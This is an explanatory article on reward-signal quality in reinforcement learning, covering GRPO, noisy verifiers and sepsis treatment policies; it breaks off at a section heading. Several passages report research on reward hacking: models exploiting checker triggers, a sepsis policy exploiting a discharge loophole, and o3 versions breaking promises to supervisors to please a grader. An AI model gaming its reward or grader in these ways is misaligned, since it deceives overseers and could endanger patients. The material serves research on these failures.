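# Reward signals in machine learning and the problem of noisy, delayed and mixed clinical outcomes

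## What a reward signal does, and what makes one clear

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get high rewards more often. Researchers have long used it for games and robots, and it is now one of the main ways to improve how language models reason. Medical researchers have spent about a decade trying to apply it to treatment decisions, mostly using old hospital records.

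Medicine gives a less clear reward signal than a game or a mathematics problem. A formal proof either passes a checker or fails, but a patient's outcome depends partly on chance and partly on how ill the patient was to begin with. The outcome may come weeks after the decision, and there is no obvious way to combine survival, organ damage and quality of life into a single number. Some of these defects harm learning more than others because of how the learning procedure uses a reward.

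### How a system learns from reward

At each step the system observes a state, meaning the information it has about the situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and observes a new state. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, written π. A policy can be probabilistic, picking action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*). One run from start to finish, such as a game or a hospital stay, is an episode.

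A single reward rarely settles whether an action was good, because actions have later consequences. The learner therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, write it in the standard form:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here *T* is the last step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward in an episode is 100 points, thirteen steps from now. It is worth 87.8 points now if γ is 0.99, and 51.3 if γ is 0.95. In a hospital setting, the choice of γ determines how much less a late death counts than an early one.

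Many training methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (billions of them, in a language model), and after each action the method shifts them in proportion to

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. *A*, the advantage, is the return minus a baseline, typically the average return from that state. In policy-gradient methods, a positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. Without a baseline, if every action earned between 100 and 101 points, the learner would raise the probability of everything it tried and take a long time to favor the slightly better actions.

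Other methods, including the one Raghu and colleagues use, estimate the expected return of each action in each state, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), and pick the action with the highest estimate. Both kinds of method depend on differences in return between actions.

### Verifiable rewards and a group of four answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model receives a problem and writes an answer. A verifier, usually an ordinary program, then checks the final answer against a key or runs the model's code against a set of tests, so no person has to grade it. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

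DeepSeek-R1's training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gets its baseline from the model's own other attempts. For each prompt the model writes *G* answers, and answer *i* has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation (implementations add a tiny constant to it, so as never to divide by zero). Take a group of four answers to an arithmetic question, of which only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

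| Rewards in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | (none) |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | (none) | 0 |

When all four answers score the same, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. This happens often. If a model gets a problem right either 90% or 10% of the time, all four scores will match in about 66% of groups. At 50%, the figure is 12.5%. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called DAPO that filters out such groups.

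Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a lone success among failures more weight than a success in an evenly split group, as the table shows. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little, and some researchers drop the division for that reason. But questions that almost every attempt fails then carry less weight, and a rare success on one of those may be the most useful result in the batch.

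The size of the reward doesn't matter, because multiplying all the rewards by 100, or adding 50 to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. For GRPO to work, some answers to a prompt must score higher than others, and the higher-scoring answers must be better.

### Four properties of a clear signal

People often say that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to medicine because it needs a clear reward signal and medicine does not supply one. MBZUAI's *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026), an article from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, takes this view, pointing out that a mathematics question has one correct answer while a medical question may have several valid ones in different words. A signal can be unclear in other ways too, and "clear" is easier to work with as four separate properties, because a signal can have some of them without the rest.

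A clear signal is correct, meaning that the reward is high when, and only when, the result the designer wants has occurred. Even simple checkers can get this wrong, for example by rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". If such errors are random, they shrink the average update to the model by multiplying it by the Youden index *J*, which is the rate at which the checker rewards right answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones.

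A clear reward signal is also prompt, meaning few other actions come between an action and its reward. It puts results on one scale, so we can tell whether any result is better than, worse than or equal to another.

Finally, a clear reward depends on the action, meaning that a different action in the same state would, on average, have brought a different reward. An accurate reward can lack this property. If a patient would survive on either of two doses, the record of survival is accurate but doesn't show which dose is better, just as identical scores for a group of four answers don't show which answer is better. Weak dependence is more common than none, and detecting it takes many patients. Under the usual statistical conventions, a randomised comparison needs about 6,000 patients on each dose to tell 82% survival from 80%.

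### A proof that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof has all four properties. Mathematicians write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

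They checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not a neighbouring one, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people reproduced the compilation, and two independent tools compared the statements. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. For two of these checkers, there is also a formal guarantee, which takes set theory as given, that no false proof can get past them. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not have reached. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records 175,187 modules compiling without errors, and one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

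All this checking was done on a finished proof, but the same kind of check can also serve as a reward in training a model, and Gupta and Joshi count Lean among the verifiers in use. The verdict comes before the prover has moved on to anything else. It is either pass or fail, and it depends only on what the prover wrote.

Even here, correctness depends partly on human judgement. The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the wording in the library. Elsewhere the wording is often faulty. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that had 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. A pass on this single scale also doesn't show whether anyone can follow the argument, and the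 Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to further work explaining the proof's new ideas.

### Sepsis as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied sepsis perhaps more than any other clinical problem. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the severe form, fluids alone no longer keep up the blood pressure, and more than 40% of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Traditionally, they give fluids until these stop helping, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and start vasopressors if the shock persists. The right balance is still debated. Too little fluid leaves organs short of blood, but too much can collect in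 the tissues and harm the organs later, so a dose that helps at first may do damage days afterward.

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues gave the problem its usual form in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided each patient's record into 4-hour steps. The total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a step make up the action, and with five levels of each there are 25 possible actions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use these boundaries, here worked out for a 4-hour step:

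| Level | Fluids in 4 hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The state summarizes the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background, using 38 measurements in Sun and Tang's version and 48 in Raghu and colleagues' version. The 4-hour step is based more on convention than on medicine. Of the thirteen earlier studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only 4-hour steps, even though a septic patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover well within four hours.

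The reward could be based on death within 90 days, the SOFA score (which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse), or blood lactate (which rises when tissues run short of oxygen).

### What the sepsis signal lacks

Death is about as unambiguous as anything in a hospital database, but a reward for survival still depends on how long deaths are counted. Among the 17,898 patients of Raghu and colleagues, 13% died in hospital. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, drew a slightly larger group from the same database, counted deaths within 90 days, and got 21%. The groups are not identical, but most of the gap must be patients who left hospital alive and died soon after. The cutoff determines whether those patients count as successes or failures. Survival is also not the only aim of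 treatment. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, warn of a "Pyrrhic Victory", in which a system secures survival through aggressive treatment at the expense of recovery.

The signal arrives late. In the data of Gottesman and colleagues, a patient goes through as many as 20 decisions, and 13 on average, before the one outcome. With 25 possible actions per step, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ possible treatment courses of 13 steps, and the database holds 19,275 patients. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that one can often judge only a whole collection of decisions, not any one of them. GRPO avoids this difficulty because a model can attempt the same problem four times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a patient. Some medical tasks do allow more frequent rewards. As Gottesman and colleagues observe, a system that manages blood sugar in diabetes could earn a reward at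 every step for keeping it in range.

SOFA and lactate can change from one step to the next, so rewards based on them need not wait for the final outcome. But such short-term measures are substitutes for mortality and may track it only weakly. Someone also has to decide how much each counts relative to the other and to death. Raghu and colleagues subtract 0.125 for each point that SOFA rises and up to 2 for a rise in lactate, then add 15 at the end if the patient survives or subtract 15 if the patient dies. They tried several weights and chose these to keep the intermediate rewards small beside the final one. Their formula subtracts 1.52 for a one-unit rise in lactate, about as much as for a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the entire scale. Few intensive care doctors would probably have picked that ratio. Sun and Tang instead give 100 for survival and nothing otherwise, while *ClinSDT*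 (2026) rewards a fall in SAPS-II, another severity score.

Dependence on the action is the hardest property to judge from the records. A patient's age, the infection itself and the antibiotics all affect survival, and the fluid dose in one 4-hour window may matter very little. Xu and colleagues argue on these grounds against using 90-day death at all. A system penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, they say, may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake, so their survival-based comparisons count only deaths in intensive care. This choice is reasonable and ties the outcome more closely to the treatment, but it ignores deaths that patients and families would count.

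A reward can also have the opposite problem of depending too directly on the action. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, bases its sepsis reward on a smoothed stand-in for SOFA and a penalty on vasopressor use. Because of the penalty, giving more of the drug in itself lowers the reward, whether or not the patient's condition has changed.

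### Whether reward design is the bottleneck

In the 2025 position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that games come with natural reward signals, whereas in healthcare people must craft, validate and interpret them. They see this work, reward engineering, as the bottleneck for applying reinforcement learning to clinical data that unfold over time. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs as contributions in their own right. Xu and colleagues start from the same premise and use language models to write the reward functions.

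In *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Luo and colleagues (2024) mention the variety of sepsis rewards as one symptom among several, but put more emphasis on poor evaluation metrics, missing baselines and set-ups that differ from study to study.

If Basu and colleagues are right, a better reward, used with the same records and algorithms, should produce treatment policies that do more for patients. If the main obstacle is elsewhere, even a perfect reward would have limited benefit, because a flawless record of who lived and who died contains no information about doses that nobody gave. Testing which view is right is difficult because comparing two rewards requires a measure independent of both. For example, Xu and colleagues choose among their candidate rewards partly by how well each correlates with survival and a stable SOFA score, which are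 two of the signals in dispute.

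## What wrong rewards do to learning

A reward can mislead a learner in three ways. The first is chance variation. A patient may die despite receiving the better of two doses, so a correctly recorded death can follow the right choice. The second is random error, such as a clerk occasionally entering a survivor as dead for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The third is systematic error, which occurs if the database counts every patient who moves to another hospital as a survivor. A learner that can order transfers could exploit this error by sending the sickest patients elsewhere.

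Chance variation and random errors mostly slow learning, and enough data can overcome both. But more data does not fix an error that the learner can exploit, and more training gives the learner more opportunities to find it. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and attribute most of the field's apparent contradictions to researchers testing different kinds of error.

### Random errors and the Youden index

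Write *r\** for the reward a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r̃* for the reward the actual verifier gives. Let ρ₊ be the false-positive rate and ρ₋ the false-negative rate. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average, and a right answer earns 1 − ρ₋. One line covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r^* = \rho_+ + J\,r^*$$

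The term in brackets is the Youden index *J*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and that average contains the same ρ₊, so the constant cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)\mid r^*] = J\,\bigl(r^*_i - \mathrm{mean}(r^*)\bigr)$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7. In a group where half the answers are right, the average reward is 0.55. Right answers score 0.35 above that on average and wrong ones 0.35 below, whereas a perfect verifier would put them 0.5 above and below the group average. The verifier's errors shrink these differences to 70% of their proper size but don't change their sign.

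This result is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which random errors also change. After that division, noise on hard problems shrinks the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers by more than *J* alone would suggest. With the same verifier and a problem that the model solves only 10% of the time, the gap falls to 47% of its error-free value.

### Learning, drift and collapse

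Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If *p* is the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly, their simplest version of GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as *p* lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. When *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out and the model learns. When it is zero, accuracy drifts without any trend. When it is negative, wrong answers take over and performance collapses. A problem the model never solves (*p* = 1) stays unsolved whatever the value of *J*, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

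They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 10,239 Python programming problems. Each group had eight answers. A test suite judged every program, and the researchers then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, the averages over five runs were as follows:

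| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change at zero is abrupt. A verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

The paper's other claim, which its title refers to, is that as long as *J* is positive, noise changes only the rate of learning and the model ends up equally good. The experiment can't establish this because training stopped after 1,410 steps, with the noisy runs still behind. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would end. Their equations also give a different result when training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Accuracy then settles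 at an intermediate level that depends on *J*, so more training may not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, although part of that loss may come from other aspects of the set-up.

The two rows with *J* at 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They support this with their convergence rates for late training, but those rates imply the opposite. The standard deviation in their formula is a better explanation. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.55 if the verifier makes only false negatives and 0.68 if it makes only false positives, because undeserved rewards far outnumber deserved ones. For a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, the gap is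 0.68 with only false negatives and 1.76 with only false positives. False positives are therefore probably worse on hard problems, and false negatives on easy ones.

### How much noise language models tolerate

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates its baseline with a second model. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed every reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, the rewards carried no information and training failed, as expected from the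 theory for *J* = 0.

A 40% flip rate means a *J* of 0.2, so the result is in the direction the formula predicts, but the gain is surprisingly large. A second experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room to answer. The model had evidently learned most of the mathematics before this training began, and almost any reward that encouraged it to work step by step was enough to make it use what it knew.

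A model without that preparation tolerates fewer wrong rewards. When Lv and colleagues repeated the test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero. The theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate, where *J* is 0.4.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the rewards of single answers, rather than of all the answers to a question, hardly counts as noise. Plesner and colleagues, whose experiments Gupta and Joshi report, found otherwise in programming tasks. Flipping whole groups at rates up to 15% kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that if four right answers all have their rewards flipped, the rewards are still equal and GRPO learns nothing from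 them, but if only one is flipped, that right answer gets an advantage of −1.73.

Training also tolerates fewer errors in the reward when another model supplies it. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues got similar results with reward models that were 85% and 75% accurate, but clearly worse results at 65%. In a different comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left a model worse than when it started. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model will work because its mistakes are seldom random.

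### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, although random rewards should teach nothing if *J* determines the outcome. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains mostly did not appear in the Llama and OLMo2 model families, and largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

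Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that under random rewards this limit favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Another group attributes the effect to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's original training data. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group replies that clipping is too weak to explain the effect and that strong models outside the Qwen family improve too.

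Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The failure on AIME 2025 fits contamination well but doesn't exclude the other mechanisms. Whichever explanation is right, a higher test score after training does not prove that the reward contained useful information. A medical model that improves after training on a doubtful clinical reward needs to be compared with the same model trained on random rewards, and tested on data it cannot have seen.

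Some earlier work reported that training on entirely incorrect answers lowered performance by only about 5%. Bridgewater (2026), in a blog post about work by Zhu and Kang, attributes the small drop to answer keys that accidentally contained many right answers. With keys that were actually wrong, accuracy fell by more than 9%. Zhu and Kang took the wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, so the key rewarded errors the model already tended to make. Unlike random flips, such errors don't cancel out over many attempts.

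### Survival as a verdict on treatment

The same arithmetic applies when a learner uses survival to judge whether a treatment was the right choice. Suppose 82% of patients survive on the better of two doses and 80% on the worse. A reward of 1 for survival accepts the worse dose whenever a patient on it survives and rejects the better dose whenever a patient on it dies. As a verifier of the choice, it therefore has a false-positive rate of 0.80, a false-negative rate of 0.18 and a *J* of 0.02.

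Nobody has recorded anything incorrectly, so more careful record-keeping would not raise *J*. The low value comes from the small effect of the dose compared with everything else that decides whether a patient lives. On average the signal still points the right way, and with unlimited patients a learner would find the better dose. The difficulty is the number of patients. The earlier figure of about 6,000 patients on each dose comes from the usual formula for one arm of a trial, with a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists):

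$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[\,0.82\times0.18+0.80\times0.20\,\bigr]}{(0.82-0.80)^2}\approx 6{,}000$$

The denominator is *J*², so halving *J* roughly quadruples the number of patients. The heavily corrupted verifier of Lv and colleagues has a *J* of 0.2, which is high by comparison. If it flipped each verdict independently, right answers would be rewarded 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, and about 94 answers of each kind would be enough to tell them apart. Some treatments do have large effects, and detecting one that raised survival from 70% to 80% would take about 290 patients per arm. But small differences seem more likely for the fine dose adjustments that reinforcement learning usually targets in intensive care.

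A language model can make up for a weak reward signal by attempting the same problem many times. In each run by Rad and colleagues, the model wrote about 164,000 programs, in groups of eight that shared an identical starting point, and a laboratory could pay for thousands more attempts at any one problem. The nearest substitute for treating the same patient repeatedly from the same starting point is to use the records of similar patients, but those patients differ in ways the database may not show, and their number is fixed. Comparing two doses with 6,000 patients each would use more than half of the 19,275 sepsis patients in the data of Gottesman and colleagues, with 23 other combinations of fluid and vasopressor left to compare.

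These results may also not carry over to sepsis, because the models that withstood heavy noise could already solve the problems and the reward only had to bring that ability out. Doctors are still trying to discover the right balance of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, so the reward itself would have to supply the new information. Llama-3.1-8B's failure is perhaps the closer precedent. The formula also assumes that chance affects outcomes equally on both doses. If doctors give the better dose mainly to sicker patients, recorded survival may be lower on that dose, in which case *J* turns negative.

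### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, a task where they could always compute the true score. With a clean checker, both models' scores rose from near 20% to about 90%.

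Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned arithmetic. A false negative trains the model to avoid whatever triggers it, so learning is only delayed if the model can find correct answers that the checker accepts. If there are none, as when a checker rejects every answer in a whole subject, the model learns nothing there.

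Systematic false positives were far more harmful, and their effect depended on which behaviour they rewarded. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write code-like text and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

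Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of answers containing the trigger *t*, and *A\** is the advantage each answer would have under a perfect checker. *C* is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Among phrases that were common at the start, those with a negative *C* led to collapse and those with a positive *C* led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive *C* could spread along with the correct answers that contained them, while rare phrases with a negative *C* faded before the model could exploit them.

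This is why an error rate measured before training predicts little about the final result. In one run, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 it was rewarding nearly every wrong answer. *J* is then close to zero and learning stalls, however high *J* was at the start. Halving the range of accepted answers, so that only errors on one side of the true value passed, made the checker more accurate at the start but made the final result worse. The one-sided error probably pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

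Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that approved empty phrases that sounded like the start of an argument. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of that model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Judges that score answers against rubrics can have similar weaknesses.

A persistent false positive can also be nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of tests for training a small coding model on 250 Python tasks. The original set, which is in common use, has about three tests per task and accepts certain wrong programs every time. The replacement has about 105 tests per task. Over 400 training steps, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks,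 with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

About 48% of the undeserved rewards went to programs that were truly wrong. The model had been making the same mistakes before training and did not make them more often as training went on, probably because each weak test accepted a particular wrong program for a particular task. That left no general habit to learn, whereas "python" worked on every problem. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might find patterns that these missed. On present evidence, the harm depends on whether the policy can find an error in the reward, exploit it across many situations, and be rewarded for behaviour that makes its real work worse.

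### Early discharge in a sepsis model

In medicine, preparing the data can introduce errors of this kind. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician of Komorowski and colleagues from its published code. That system sorts patients' conditions into 750 groups. It then estimates from the records how likely a patient is to move between groups after each treatment, and searches for the policy that earns the most reward in the resulting simulation. The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

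Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the learned policy and checked whether the results made clinical sense. Many simulated stays ended implausibly soon. One real patient had collapsed and was found to have advanced lung cancer. He died within 90 days, but all five simulations from his starting condition ended in survival, two of them after only four hours.

Part of the cause was how the original researchers handled long stays. They cut every record off after 20 four-hour steps, then added an artificial final step leading directly to survival or death at 90 days. Many patients at step 20 were still in intensive care, some on aggressive treatment. The simulated world does not track elapsed time, so it could not place these endings at step 20. Matching the total number of endings therefore raised the probability of an immediate ending at every earlier step, including for critically ill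 patients.

The policy learned to use this loophole. Among simulated stays in which the patient survived to discharge, 52.8% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before they leave intensive care, so most of those simulated successes could not happen in a hospital. The survival records were correct, so an audit of recorded deaths would not have revealed the problem.

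The policy could also favor a treatment because of chance variation in survival. For one woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery, it recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a moderate vasopressor dose. Doctors most often gave patients in her condition about 30 mL and no vasopressor. In the training records, 148 of the 161 patients in that condition who received the usual treatment survived. All six who received the rarer treatment survived, so the policy recommended it. But if the rarer treatment had the same 92% survival rate as the usual one, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time.

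A learner that searches many rarely used treatments for the highest average will often pick one that was merely lucky. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 conditions in which doctors had least often chosen the treatment the policy recommended. Doctors had used that treatment about six times per condition on average, and the most common one about 155 times. Their usual choice involved no vasopressor in 99 of these conditions, but the policy recommended one in 87. A language model that wrongly favours a lucky answer will try it again and be corrected when it fails, but a policy trained on fixed records never gets that correction. Random variation can therefore do lasting damage to such a policy, whereas in other settings that takes a systematic error.

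### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may also learn to aim for the grader's approval in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model aiming for approval behaves like one aiming to do the task whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could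 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in trivial matters, such as the style of quotation marks, while its response to disagreements between other authorities changed little. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps simply because honesty came up in them so often. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

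These versions of o3 are not the product that OpenAI released. The finding matters more for language models that give medical advice than for the sepsis policies discussed above, which are far too simple to represent a grader. A policy normally has to find a flaw in the reward by chance before it can learn to exploit it, but a model that reasons about its grader could predict where the flaws are. Højmark and colleagues compare the problem to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, and so gave the right outputs in training for a reason that would not hold elsewhere.

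### Corrections for known error rates

If the error rates are known and the errors are random, simple algebra removes the bias. The backward correction replaces each reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{J}$$

which averages exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In the survival example, it would turn a survival into a reward of 10 and a death into −40. The better dose then earns 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 40 = 1 on average, and the worse dose earns 0. But single rewards now swing by 50 points to convey a difference of one, and telling the doses apart still takes about 6,000 patients per arm. The correction restores the size of the signal and magnifies the noise by the same factor.

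With GRPO, the correction must come after the group comparison, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. The forward correction avoids dividing by *J* and needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues, who developed it, estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a simple checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted errors depended on the format of the answer. With the natural errors of a real checker, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

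Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys violate that assumption. On them, the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the answers helped. No one has yet tested either method on a false positive that the model can learn to trigger. A fixed correction would probably fail in that case, since the error rate rises as the model exploits the false positive.

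For errors that a model can exploit, Egashira and colleagues tried switching between the faulty checker and a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model generally kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

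Clinical researchers have no perfect checker to switch to, and they don't know the error rates needed for a correction. In the survival example, ρ₊ is the survival rate on the worse dose, and *J* is the difference in survival rate between the two doses. To estimate them, researchers must find out which dose is better, which is the question the learner was supposed to answer.

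## Outcomes that arrive late, and early measurements used in their place

A typical sepsis study covers 72 hours of care. Raghu and colleagues, for example, start up to 24 hours before the diagnosis and stop 48 hours after it. Divided into 4-hour steps, this period contains 18 decisions about fluids and vasopressors, followed by a single reward for whether the patient lived. Even if the hospital records that outcome perfectly, the learning algorithm still has to determine which of the 18 decisions contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. Many researchers try to make this easier by also rewarding early signs of recovery, such as a fall in lactate, but an early sign can improve while the patient's chances of survival get worse.

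### One reward for eighteen decisions

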